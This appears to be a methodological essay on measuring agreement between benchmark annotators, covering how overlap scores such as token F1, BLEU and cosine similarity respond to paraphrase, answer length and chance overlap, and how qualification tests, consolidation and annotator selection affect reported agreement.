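The cosine responded little to the corrections. One annotator changed only 5 of the 15 questions and another changed all 15, yet the average cosine between their versions was 0.93. For ten of the questions, the cosine compared the original text with a corrected version. Even if the other five pairs had a perfect cosine of 1, those ten must have averaged about 0.9. The corrections could be important, such as adding the treatment that a trial used for comparison. Fleiss' kappa for whether a question needed changing at all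 was 0.06, barely above chance.

A cosine also means little without a cross-item baseline, which the paper does not give. If questions about different charts had an average cosine of 0.20, correcting for that baseline would change the 0.95 to 0.94. If the average were 0.84, as *RECOM* found for BERTScore on shuffled Reddit answers, the corrected value would be 0.69. Medical research questions share a pattern (does this treatment improve that outcome in these patients?), so their baseline could well be high.

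Texts that share a topic can have a high embedding cosine even when their meanings differ and random pairs score low. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), different language models' responses to the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.82, against 0.11 for randomly paired responses. Correcting for that baseline only lowers the average to 0.80. But people rated one pair with a cosine of 0.85 only 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning. Over 90 pairs, the cosine's correlation with these ratings was 0.42, lower than BLEU's 0.54. Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61.

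A more useful comparison for annotators would be with answers that are on topic but wrong. If the correct answer and a plausible wrong one have a cosine similarity of 0.90, an average of 0.95 between annotators is weak evidence that they agree.

### Longer comments that interpret a text

Overlap scores do even worse when annotators interpret a text instead of extracting facts from it. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) studied teachers' comments on students' reasoning in maths lessons and on student essays. The comments averaged about 140 words, and the researchers added some written by language models. Other experienced teachers then read three comments on the same lesson or essay and picked the one whose ideas differed most from the other two. They did this 640 times for maths and 458 times for essays.

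The researchers turned each measure's similarity scores into a probability that each comment was the odd one out. They then calculated the distance from the teachers' choices, where 0 is a perfect match. In an earlier version of the paper, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025) had instead ranked pairs of comments by similarity and correlated each measure's ranking with the teachers':

| Measure | Distance, maths | Distance, essays | Rank correlation, maths | Rank correlation, essays |
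|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities (guessing) | 0.650 | 0.493 | – | – |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Embeddings (GPT2-XL) | 0.653 | 0.481 | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| Language-model judge (GPT-4.1) | 0.541 | 0.374 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The distances make BLEU and embeddings look almost useless, partly because the calculation makes the probabilities proportional to the similarity scores. Cosines of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91 become probabilities of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, which is nearly the same as guessing, even if the order is right. The rank correlations avoid this problem and show that BLEU contained some information about the teachers' judgments. BLEU still scored far below the 0.81 and 0.91 that the researchers got by resampling the teachers' own choices.

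Writing style explains some of the embeddings' errors. When the researchers rewrote two of the maths comments more formally without changing their content, embedding similarities rose by 17% to 82%, depending on the model. The language-model judges' scores changed by 5% or less. Two comments are a very small test, but a benchmark builder who tells annotators to write formally could raise their average cosine similarity without increasing their agreement.

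How the researchers questioned the judge also mattered. GPT-4.1 matched the teachers better when it picked the odd one out than when it scored pairs directly, with distances for maths of 0.541 and 0.624 respectively. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, so newer models may match the teachers more closely. Nam and colleagues recommend using such judges to sort comments before people review them, not to replace the reviewers.

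### More references, stricter wording, or marking

Benchmark builders can reduce the effect of paraphrase by collecting more reference answers, which give a correct answer more chances to match. When Bulian and colleagues scored models against all the available references (three per question on average) instead of one, F1 rose by about 7.5 points but was still about 2 points below the score based on human judgments of equivalence.

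SQuAD-style scoring compares an answer with each reference answer and keeps only the best match. This works for scoring systems but is risky as evidence of annotator agreement. Adding annotators can raise an answer's score but never lower it, and a careless answer can score well by matching another careless one.

Guidelines can standardize wording by requiring, for example, metres for lengths and names without possessives, which would remove two of the mismatches in the first table. But annotators don't always follow guidelines. Asked whether Tesla had graduated, one SQuAD annotator broke the rules by answering "no", which got an F1 of 0 against "He never graduated from the university". Wullschleger and colleagues also point out that standard terms take time to develop, and that fixing them too early can exclude observations nobody expected. Strict wording makes most sense when the builder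 already knows what kinds of answer to expect.

Giving annotators a draft to correct makes agreement hard to interpret. In the medical-review dataset, the annotators also checked a preselected conclusion for every study, and nobody changed any of them. Either all the conclusions were right or nobody checked them carefully. The researchers sensibly left this task out of their agreement figures.

Having annotators mark answers in a passage limits the possible wordings and lets benchmark builders compute kappa on words. It does not eliminate paraphrase. SQuAD's annotators marked their answers, and Risch and colleagues still found hundreds of answer pairs with no words in common. Marking is also unsuited to interpretation. In *IDEAlign*, the average BLEU between teachers' comments and the text they commented on was 0.013 for essays and 0.0004 for maths lessons, so the text did not contain the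 teachers' ideas for anyone to mark.

### Having people judge equivalence

The most direct remedy is to have people judge whether the annotators' answers mean the same thing. Only the pairs that don't match exactly need judging. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs match exactly, and two judges independently read the other 40. They agree that 25 are equivalent and 10 are different. They disagree on the remaining 5, where one judge calls three equivalent and the other judge calls the other two equivalent.

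A builder should report two figures from this, which are easy to confuse. The annotators agreed in meaning on 85 to 90 of the 100 items, depending on how the judges settle the five split decisions. The judges agreed with each other on 35 of 40 items, for a kappa of 0.71. This kappa measures how reliable the judgments are, not how well the annotators agreed.

If the answers are varied, the annotators' agreement figure needs little correction for chance, because answers to different questions will rarely mean the same thing. If only a few answers are possible, the judges can sort them into categories, and the benchmark builder can compute an ordinary kappa between the annotators.

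Judges need to see the question, since "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" are equivalent only because the question asks about teachers. They also need a rule for added detail, which affects overlap scores too. Including some pairs that are similar but not equivalent, such as the two statements about NP, would show whether the judges are too lenient.

People can make these judgments consistently when the answers are short and factual. Bulian and colleagues' study reports an alpha of 0.84, and *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.90 between two people who judged whether database entries matched. Judging whether stories are similar is much harder. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) cites an alpha of 0.33, on a dataset that its creators had filtered to keep the difficult cases. With agreement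 that low, the judges' verdicts can't be used to determine whether the annotators agreed. People may find it easier to pick the odd one out of three, as in *IDEAlign*, than to judge pairs.

Language models can do the judging more cheaply, but high overall agreement with people can hide the error the judging was supposed to fix. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, individual model judges had a kappa of about 0.80 with human graders. Yet they rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the stored one, compared with about 5% of the answers that graders had labelled simply correct. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.79 between a model judge and two experts' consensus on how to group answers by meaning, but this version of kappa gives partial credit for near agreement, and the exact scores matched only 66%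 of the time.

A cheaper compromise is to run two model judges and have people read the pairs the judges disagree on. In *CulturalRiddles*, human graders also disagreed more often on those answers. People should also check a sample of the pairs that both models reject, because two models can miss the same paraphrase.

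## What answer length does to overlap scores

Two annotators who use the same vocabulary can still get very different overlap scores depending on how much they write. A single differing word lowers the score far more when the answers are short. If one annotator writes much more than the other, their score can't be high even when both are right. Long answers also share more words by chance.

### One different word

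Suppose two annotators write n words each, and their answers differ in one word. They share n − 1 tokens, and the two answers have 2n tokens in total:

token F1 = 2(n − 1) / 2n = 1 − 1/n

When two answers of the same length differ in one word, they score 0 if they are one word long, 0.50 if they are two words long and 0.90 if they are ten words long, no matter which word differs. If two annotators date a shipwreck to "March 1912" and "May 1912", they score 0.50. If they put the same dates into the sentence "the ferry sank in March 1912 after striking rocks off the island" (ten words without its articles), they score 0.90, even though they still disagree about the month.

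Typical answer lengths differ enough between benchmarks to affect overlap scores. In *MeeQA* (Apel, Braude and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked the answers to questions that people had asked in real meetings. The answers averaged 31.1 tokens, compared with 15 in QuAC, a benchmark of conversational questions, and 3.2 in SQuAD. At those averages, replacing one word lowers the overlap score by about 0.31 in SQuAD and 0.03 in MeeQA.

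### When one answer is longer

If one answer has m tokens and the other has n, with m no greater than n, they can share at most m tokens. Therefore:

token F1 ≤ 2m / (m + n)

Asked why a dam failed, one annotator writes "heavy spring rain" and another writes "heavy spring rain filled the reservoir faster than its spillway could empty it". Not counting "the", the answers have 3 and 12 tokens, so they score 6/15, or 0.40. This is the maximum for answers of these lengths, although both may be right. The maximum depends only on the ratio of the lengths. It is 0.67 when one answer is twice as long as the other and 0.18 when one is ten times as long.

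Bulian and colleagues give an example from SQuAD. For a question about why Warsaw has so many plant species, the reference answer was just "location", while a model's 13-word answer named the location and described the surrounding regions. The added detail was relevant, but the F1 was 0.14, the highest score possible for answers of those lengths.

This happens often when language models answer in full sentences. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) found that about 61% of the good answers that received low F1 scores were simply more elaborate than the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, whether or not they were accurate. The F1 form of ROUGE-L has the same ceiling as token F1, so a 100-token answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference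 has at least 18 tokens. Few references in factual question answering are that long.

Publishing precision and recall alongside F1 helps to reveal differences in answer length. For a single pair, precision divided by recall equals the reference's length divided by the other answer's length. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2* (Xie, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in answering financial questions. Two systems had nearly the same average F1, at 30.7% and 30.4%. The first had a precision of 28.2% and a recall of 40.4%, so its answers were probably longer than the references. The second had a precision of 36.5% and a recall of 30.7%, so its answers were probably shorter. Precision and recall would also show whether one annotator habitually writes more than another.

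### How other scores respond

The table gives each score for answers without repeated words. In the last column, a twelve-word answer contains the whole of a three-word one:

| Score | One word of two replaced | One word of ten replaced | Three words within twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-1, recall only | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 or 0.25 |
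| BLEU, single words | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 or 0.25 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0 | 0.66 to 0.88 | 0 |

Exact match has no problem with chance overlap, but long written answers almost never match exactly. The ceiling for Jaccard similarity is m/n.

If one answer contains another and is four times as long, recall-only ROUGE gives a perfect score when the shorter answer is the reference and 0.25 when the longer one is. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness*, recall correlated better than F1 with human judgments of correctness (0.60 against 0.47) because recall did not penalize extra detail. A benchmark builder could get the same advantage by always treating the shorter of two annotators' answers as the reference. But "rain" would then score perfectly against "infrequent rain", and an annotator who copied the whole passage would be scored as agreeing with nearly everyone.

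When a candidate is shorter than its reference, BLEU multiplies the score by a brevity penalty. *StyleRec* (2025) gives this penalty as e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the candidate and r is the number in the reference. For a three-word candidate and a twelve-word reference, the penalty is e^(−3), or 0.05. If the longer answer is the candidate, there is no penalty, but only 3 of its 12 words match, which gives 0.25. When BLEU is computed over a whole collection, the penalty depends on total lengths, so an annotator's short and long answers can offset each other.

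### Chance overlap grows with length

Unrelated answers tend to get higher F1 scores as they get longer. In two short, unrelated answers of n words each, a word that makes up a share p of all text appears in each answer with a probability of about np, and in both with a probability of about (np)². Dividing by n gives the word's average contribution to F1, about np², which doubles when the length doubles. In very long answers, the word appears about np times in each, so its contribution levels off at p.

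Longer answers overlap more by chance. The word "of", for example, makes up about 3% of English text. If annotators chose words at random, "of" would add 0.001 to the F1 of one-word answers, 0.004 for five-word answers and 0.017 for fifty-word answers. Total chance overlap is the sum of these contributions from every word in the vocabulary, including topic words from a document both annotators read.

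Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, measured chance overlap on ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from a Reddit forum. They scored several kinds of answer against the human answers to each question, of which there were 12 on average, and kept the best match:

| Answer scored | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 0.178 | 0.162 |
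| The question itself, copied five times | 0.166 | 0.200 |
| The longest human answer | 0.267 | 0.212 |
| Their own system's answer | 0.256 | 0.244 |

With the random answers as the baseline, the corrected ROUGE-L for the longest human answer is only 0.06. Copying the question scored almost as high as answering it. The system had the highest ROUGE-L, but people preferred the longest human answer to the system's by 68% to 14%. The scores for human answers don't show how well independent annotators would agree, because Reddit users can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them, as Krishna and colleagues point out.

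In 2026, *RECOM* found similar chance overlap with shorter texts. Models' answers averaged 12 to 33 words and the human replies 19. Shuffled answers scored 0.15 on ROUGE-1 (token F1 after reducing words to their stems), compared with 0.22 to 0.25 for real ones, so roughly two-thirds of the average real score could have come from chance. But each score was the highest across a median of 14 human replies, which raises the baseline. Because the two studies used different numbers of references, their baselines can't be combined to show how fast chance overlap grows with answer length.

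In *RECOM*, answer length typically explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between real and shuffled answers. Subtracting a baseline may therefore remove most of the effect of length when lengths vary only moderately. Length had a greater effect on comparisons between writers. The largest difference between two models on BERTScore precision was 0.63 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.09 after the researchers controlled for answer length. Likewise, an annotator who seems to agree unusually well with colleagues may just write shorter answers.

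### Why averages from different datasets are not comparable

These effects can put datasets in the wrong order. In this invented example, two annotators answer every question in three datasets:

| Dataset | Words per answer | What the annotators wrote | Average F1 | Items on which they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 and 2 | Identical answers on 80% of items, one decisive word different on the rest | 0.90 | 80% |
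| Explanations | 20 and 20 | One decisive word different on every item | 0.95 | 0% |
| Causes | 3 and 12 | The same correct cause, with harmless detail in the longer answer | 0.40 | 100% |

F1 is highest for the explanations, where the annotators never agree, and lowest for the dates, where they always do. Correcting for chance doesn't change the order. With baselines of 0.20 for the explanations and 0.02 for the dates, the corrected scores are 0.94 and 0.90.

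Human F1 was 0.643 on MeeQA's answerable test questions, compared with 0.868 on SQuAD. A single-word difference hardly lowers the score of a 31-token answer, so MeeQA's annotators probably agreed less. But the gap of 0.225 doesn't measure how much less, partly because Apel and colleagues required word positions to match, which the SQuAD score does not.

A better comparison for the same dataset is a simple rule that always marks the first turn after the question. This rule scored 0.612 and matched an annotator's answer exactly 47.3% of the time, while another annotator did so 47.8% of the time. Much of the human agreement may therefore have come from an obvious default. Krippendorff's alpha on individual words was 0.555, but alpha compares annotators with random marking, which is far easier to beat than this rule.

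### Length limits and length bands

Guidelines can limit how much annotators write. If every answer must have between 5 and 10 words, the F1 ceiling never falls below 0.67. A maximum alone is less effective. *RECOM* told all five models to stay under 50 words, and the most verbose model still wrote nearly three times as much as the briefest. Limits also force annotators to leave things out, and different annotators may omit different things.

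Another option is to discard items outside a narrow length range. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words, which left 286 articles from one dataset and 276 from another. That suits an experiment, but a benchmark builder who did this would report agreement on an unusual part of the data.

Reporting scores by length band keeps all the items. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) recommends comparing summarisers only within the same length band. In its tests, using about the first 18 words of a text as the summary instead of the first 8 raised ROUGE-1 F1 by 4.2 points.

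Each length band needs its own cross-item baseline. Shuffling answers of all lengths together pairs short answers with long ones, which limits how much they can overlap and makes the baseline too low. For example, if short answers average 0.70 with a baseline of 0.02, and long ones average 0.55 with a baseline of 0.25, the corrected scores are 0.69 and 0.40. This gap is wider than the gap between the raw scores. Splitting the items into bands leaves fewer in each, so the averages are less certain.

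A difference between length bands may reflect real disagreement rather than an artefact of the formula. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), the three best AI judges disagreed with a human annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The comparison used judgments rather than overlap scores, so long answers seem to be harder to judge as well as harder to score.

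### Dropping function words or counting word pairs

Deleting function words such as "of" and "than" reduces chance overlap. Krishna and colleagues found that human answers shared 54% of their words with documents retrieved for the question and 40% with random documents. When the researchers counted only nouns, names and numbers that were not in the question, the figures were 29% and 15%. Overlap with random documents thus fell from about three-quarters of the overlap with retrieved documents to about half.

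Deleting stopwords shortens answers, so each remaining word has a larger effect on the overlap score. It can also remove words that change an answer's meaning, since many standard stopword lists include "not". Without that word, "the plan was not approved" becomes identical to "the plan was approved".

Counting runs of two words has a similar benefit. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) compared questions with their passages. The overlap in single words was 33% for the part that held the answer and 28% for the rest, while the overlap in two-word runs was 10% and 3%, respectively. In *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026), which compared two systems that write survey papers, the correlation between extra length and a higher score was 0.67 for single words and 0.39 for two-word runs. However, replacing one word in the middle of an answer breaks two runs, so harmless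 rewording lowers the score more than it does with single words.

### Comparing long answers claim by claim

A long answer often makes several claims, and annotators may agree on only some of them. Wullschleger and colleagues expect this to make agreement on longer texts harder to measure. A builder can split both answers into claims, match them one to one and use the score for lists, which is twice the number of matched claims divided by the total number of claims in both answers.

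The longer answer about the dam claims that heavy spring rain filled the reservoir and that the spillway could not empty it fast enough. The shorter answer makes only the first claim, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67, instead of 0.40. The ceiling of 2m / (m + n) still applies, but m and n now count claims, so an annotator loses credit for extra content rather than extra words. This works only if someone judges whether the claims have the same meaning. If token F1 scores each pair of claims instead, the ceiling based on word counts again limits the score for a brief and a wordy version of the same claim.

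Splitting answers into claims introduces its own disagreements. If the builder treats the longer answer about the dam as a single claim, the score rises from 0.67 to 1. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators divided citizens' contributions to a public consultation into units of argument. Their F1 was 0.72 to 0.77 when a 50% overlap counted as a match, but 0.42 to 0.44 when the units had to align perfectly. The same person or program should therefore split both annotators' answers.

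Programs need careful instructions to extract content units. In *SCURank* (2026), GPT-4o (2024) extracted units from summaries. Their ROUGE-1 F1 with reference units was 0.51 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no examples, and 0.75 to 0.79 when it contained three. Using whole sentences as units is simpler. The sentence-based metric in *SMART* (2022) improved relative to ROUGE as summaries grew longer than about 43 tokens. But a sentence can contain several claims, as the one about the dam does.

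Claims also differ in importance. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) weights each point in a reference answer and reports that its scores are less vulnerable to response length than those of other methods. When measuring annotator agreement, the builder should set the weights before seeing which annotators agreed.

Checking many small units takes time and can be less reliable than judging the whole. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts rated the relevance of medical answers. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.71 for whole answers but only about 0.3 for individual sentences. The relevance of a background sentence may be hard to judge on its own. For correctness, ratings of three sentences per answer varied less than ratings of whole answers, so a benchmark builder may be able to check a sample of the claims instead of all.

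## How qualification tests and annotator selection affect agreement

Many benchmark builders require candidates to pass a qualification test, a trial task, before annotating the benchmark. Excluding people who guess or misunderstand the instructions improves the answers and raises agreement as measured by word overlap. The overlap score also rises when the test excludes people who give correct answers in other words or at another length, even though this does not improve the answers.

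### From pilot task to hidden checks

On crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, selection often starts with a worker's record. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), a benchmark for summarising several news articles at once, required at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. Candidates then took three tests in which they judged whether summaries were faithful to the articles. The researchers had annotated the same material and excluded workers whose annotations differed too much from theirs. Sixteen people passed all three tests.

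Builders who also want to train annotators often start with a short pilot task open to many workers, and invite those who do reasonably well to training. The candidates read the guidelines and answer trial items that an expert has already answered. The builder compares the two sets of answers, tells the candidates what they got wrong, and may repeat this with new items before deciding whom to keep. This feedback changes the wording of the candidates' answers as well as their accuracy. A candidate who is told that the expected answer was "a storm", not "the ferry sank because of a storm", will probably write shorter answers afterwards.

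People who pass a test can become careless later, so some builders hide checks in the real work. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) used 1,436 annotators to judge computer-generated images. It combined training and an exam with "honeypots" (items with known answers that look like ordinary ones), daily limits and blocks based on response times.

Researchers also screen annotators for suspicious patterns in their answers. For *SESSIONINTENTBENCH*, a benchmark about online shoppers' intentions, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) required candidates to answer at least 20 test questions and score above 75%. They then removed workers who nearly always chose answers on the same side of the scale, which left 11 of the 300 initial candidates. The second filter is harder to justify than the first, because some of these workers may have been readier than others to call something plausible. One excluded worker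 had chosen the first two options 81% of the time, but on one of the benchmark's four tasks, 72% of the final labels were on that side too.

### When the pass mark is an overlap score

If candidates choose from fixed categories, the builder can count how many of their choices match the expert's. If they write their answers, the builder can compute token F1 between each trial answer and the expert's, and require a minimum average. Suppose the test has ten questions and the pass mark is 0.70:

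| | Trial answers | Correct answers | Average F1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First candidate** | Five identical to the expert's, two with harmless extra detail (0.50 each), three paraphrases with no shared words (0 each) | 10 | 0.60 | Fail |
| **Second candidate** | Seven identical to the expert's, three of four words with one decisive word wrong (0.75 each) | 7 | 0.925 | Pass |

If a benchmark builder grades a qualification test by word overlap, a candidate who got everything right can be rejected for wording the answers differently from the stored ones, while a candidate who got three answers wrong is hired. The builder can reduce this risk by storing several acceptable answers to each trial question and by reading the low-scoring answers before rejecting anyone.

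It also helps to have a second expert take the test. If that expert averages only 0.65 against the first expert's answers, a pass mark of 0.70 requires candidates to share the first expert's wording. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, set a cut-off this way for a sentence sentiment task. Two students from the lab had average errors of 0.09 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Kummerfeld counted an average error below 0.15 as reasonable work.

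A short test with a strict pass mark also rejects many good annotators by chance. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille et al., 2022) tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers on judging summaries. Each candidate answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries and could make at most one mistake across all 18 answers. If the answers are independent, someone who gets 90% of such questions right passes only 45% of the time. Someone who guesses almost never passes, so a strict test works well if the builder has plenty of candidates and mainly wants to avoid bad ones.

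### Trained workers and a second pair of eyes

In *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*, Roit, Klein and colleagues (2020) trained crowd workers to write questions about a sentence and highlight the answers in it. For each verb, the workers use a template to ask who did what to whom. If the sentence says that around 47 people could be arrested, including the councillor, one question is "Who might be arrested?" and its answers are "47 people" and "the councillor".

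The researchers first opened the task to the crowd, then contacted workers who did reasonably well. Thirty of them read short guidelines and annotated two rounds of 15 verbs. After each round, they received detailed feedback by email on errors and missed answers, which the researchers found by automatically comparing the workers' annotations with an expert's. Training each worker took about two hours of the worker's time, which was paid, and about half an hour of a trainer's. The researchers kept 11 of the 30.

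Two of these workers then annotated each verb independently, and a third consolidated their work by merging and correcting the two versions. Agreement was 79.8 F1 between single workers, measured over 150 verbs, and 84.1 F1 between consolidated versions from separate teams of three, averaged over four experiments with 35 verbs each. For both scores, two highlighted answers counted as a match if they overlapped by at least half, even if their questions differed. When the questions had to match as well, agreement was only 67.8, probably because the matching rule rejected many questions that meant the same thing.

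Roit and colleagues also compared their data with an earlier dataset of the same kind, which FitzGerald and colleagues had built with untrained workers. The precision and recall below are from a comparison with expert annotations of 100 verbs, after the researchers had corrected the automatic scoring by hand:

| | Untrained workers | Trained workers with consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.4% | 88.0% |
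| Recall | 70.5% | 95.5% |
| Valid questions per verb | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Cost per verb | about 51 cents | 54.2 cents |

The trained workers' answers were only slightly more precise, but they covered far more of what the experts found, at nearly the same cost.

Selection and training can't take all the credit for this. In the earlier dataset, one worker wrote all the questions for a verb. Others checked the questions and marked their own answers, but nobody added questions that the first worker had missed. A second writer could have made a large difference even without any training. If each writer finds 70.5% of the answers and they miss different ones at random, together they find:

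1 − (1 − 0.705)² = 0.91

The real gain would be smaller, because people tend to miss the same difficult answers. Still, a second writer might account for much of the rise to 95.5%.

The guidelines also changed, requiring workers to split combined answers into separate ones, which the earlier guidelines had left open. The researchers found that this explained some of the extra answers. Three of the authors produced the expert annotations by selecting, correcting and adding to the merged answers from both datasets. They did not know where each answer came from, which prevented deliberate favouritism, but they probably followed the same conventions their workers had learned.

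The agreement figures don't isolate the effect of selection either, because there is no matching figure for untrained workers or for the 19 trainees who were not kept. To separate the effects, a builder would need to have trained and untrained workers annotate the same items under the same guidelines, then compare the two groups with and without consolidation.

### How much consolidation adds

*QA-Align* (Brook Weiss, Roit et al., 2021) used a similar procedure for a different task. Annotators read two sentences about related events and matched the question-answer pairs that expressed the same fact, such as one person buying something and another selling it. Workers first did a trial task open to all. The researchers then gave them guidelines, a follow-up survey and three practice rounds with detailed feedback, and kept the six best.

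Two individual annotators agreed at 71 F1 on average, and they agreed completely on 44% of the sentence pairs. A third worker resolved the disagreements on the rest. When separate teams of three annotated the same 100 sentence pairs, their final versions agreed at 84 F1. Brook Weiss and colleagues found that most disagreements came from one annotator overlooking a match, and fewer from real ambiguity.

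Omissions explain why consolidation helps so much. Suppose annotators never make a wrong match but each overlooks 29% of the correct ones at random. The expected F1 between two of them is about 0.71. Two annotators together overlook only about 8% (0.29²), so the F1 between two merged versions should be about 0.92. The observed 0.84 is roughly halfway between these values. The remaining disagreement must come from matches that are hard for everyone to see, from ambiguity, or from differences between the workers who made the final decisions.

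The same calculation for Roit and colleagues' workers predicts a rise from 0.80 to 0.96, but agreement rose only to 0.84. It therefore seems that either random omissions caused less of the workers' disagreement, or the consolidators made different choices.

A team's agreement should not be compared with another benchmark's figure for single annotators, or used for any part of a dataset that skipped consolidation. *QA-Align* used two annotators and an arbitrator only for its development and test sets, at 82 cents per sentence pair. A single worker annotated each pair in the training set for 30 cents.

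Changing the task can raise agreement as well. In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) relabelled more than 106,000 sentences according to the relationship between two people, places or organisations. Fleiss' kappa was 0.77, up from 0.54 in the original dataset. They introduced quality checks for annotators, but they also rewrote confusing definitions, added an option for faulty items and merged categories that were hard to tell apart. Merging two categories that people confuse raises agreement even with the same annotators.

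### Selected against unselected workers

Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of selection, because they gave selected and unselected workers the same new task. Of their 200 candidates, 26 passed the first test. The researchers then tested the endurance of these 26 by asking them to rate 40 summaries in ten batches, and 12 finished. In the final comparison, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.534 among the eight selected workers who completed the task, and 0.080 among 276 unselected workers.

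Some of this difference may come from practice, since the selected workers each completed all 30 batches of the final task, while the others completed two on average. But there is also evidence from the first test that selection itself raised agreement. That test included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers, which 62 of the 200 workers failed to follow. Leaving them out raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41 with no change to anyone else's answers. These workers had probably not been reading, so removing them was a real improvement.

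Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve agreement among the unselected workers by filtering them with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of everyone's labels. With a strict threshold, alpha rose to 0.754, compared with 0.534 for the selected workers. But this kept only 7.6% of the workers, and 12 of the 30 batches had no ratings left. The researchers also computed alpha on the same ratings they had used to filter the workers. Filtering this way raises agreement partly by keeping people who happened to agree, so a benchmark builder should measure agreement on new items after choosing the annotators.

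It is unclear whether selection made the ratings more accurate. On 50 sampled questions, the selected workers' ratings correlated at 0.03 with experts' ratings. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another (alpha = 0.52). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee correctness and suggest adding a separate check for it.

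*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that screening out bots is not enough to ensure high agreement. In the study, 165 US crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from an earlier annotation task. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and used several checks for bots and poor data, but the crowd workers still agreed with other human annotators consistently less than language models did.

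### What qualification costs workers

Kummerfeld tested how well a worker's record on Mechanical Turk predicts good work. Workers marked mentions of two people or things in a 244-word document, and Kummerfeld counted an F-score of at least 80 against the stored annotations as a good effort. Fewer than a quarter of workers with approval rates below 99% reached that score. In a follow-up with workers who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, 60 of 92 reached it.

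The number of approved tasks mattered less consistently. Workers with more approved tasks did better on the marking task, but the pattern on the sentiment task was U-shaped. Kummerfeld concluded that builders could lower the common requirement of 5,000 approved tasks to 2,500 without much loss of quality.

That would make a considerable difference to workers, because most of the tasks open to beginners pay very little. Kummerfeld estimated from workers' posts in online forums that reaching 5,000 approved tasks takes about 2.25 months, or nearly 200 hours at 20 hours a week. At the same rate, the 10,000 tasks required for *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* would take almost 400 hours.

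The tests can also be badly paid. Kummerfeld objects to unpaid screening questions because people who fail them have worked without pay. Zhang and colleagues paid candidates $1 for the first test, listed in their cost table as $2 an hour. Kummerfeld recommends Roit and colleagues' approach, in which workers start with a short task that has few or no entry requirements, and only those who do well may continue.

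### Higher agreement without better answers

Suppose six annotators answer the same questions, and all their answers are correct. Three are terse and three are wordy. Token F1 averages 0.8 between two annotators with the same style and 0.4 between a terse one and a wordy one, the ceiling for answers of three and twelve words. Six of the 15 possible pairs share a style and nine do not, so the average for the whole pool is:

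(6 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.4) / 15 = 0.56

If the builder keeps only the terse annotators, average agreement rises by 0.24 to 0.80, although none of the rejected annotators made a mistake.

This can happen without anyone intending it. An expert who writes terse trial answers will fail the wordy candidates on any test scored by overlap. A rule that repeatedly drops the annotator with the lowest average agreement can have the same effect. At first, all six average 0.56 with their colleagues, so the rule has no reason to prefer either style. But if one wordy annotator leaves for any reason, the two remaining wordy annotators average 0.50 and the terse ones 0.60:

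| Annotators left | Average of a terse annotator | Average of a wordy annotator | Average of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 terse, 3 wordy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 terse, 2 wordy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 terse, 1 wordy | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 terse | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |

From then on, the rule removes the wordy annotators one by one. Measuring agreement on new items would not reveal the problem, because the remaining annotators would still write tersely.

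Multi-SimLex, a collection of word pairs in twelve languages, used a rule of this kind for ratings. Annotators scored 1,888 pairs in their language from 0 to 6 for similarity of meaning. Multi-SimLex then asked them to reconsider any score at least 1.5 points from the average of the others' scores. The annotators couldn't see the other scores, but someone who had given a 6 could easily guess that the average was lower. Finally, Multi-SimLex repeatedly dropped the annotator whose scores correlated least with everyone else's, keeping at least ten per language. Of the 145 people who started, 125 remained.

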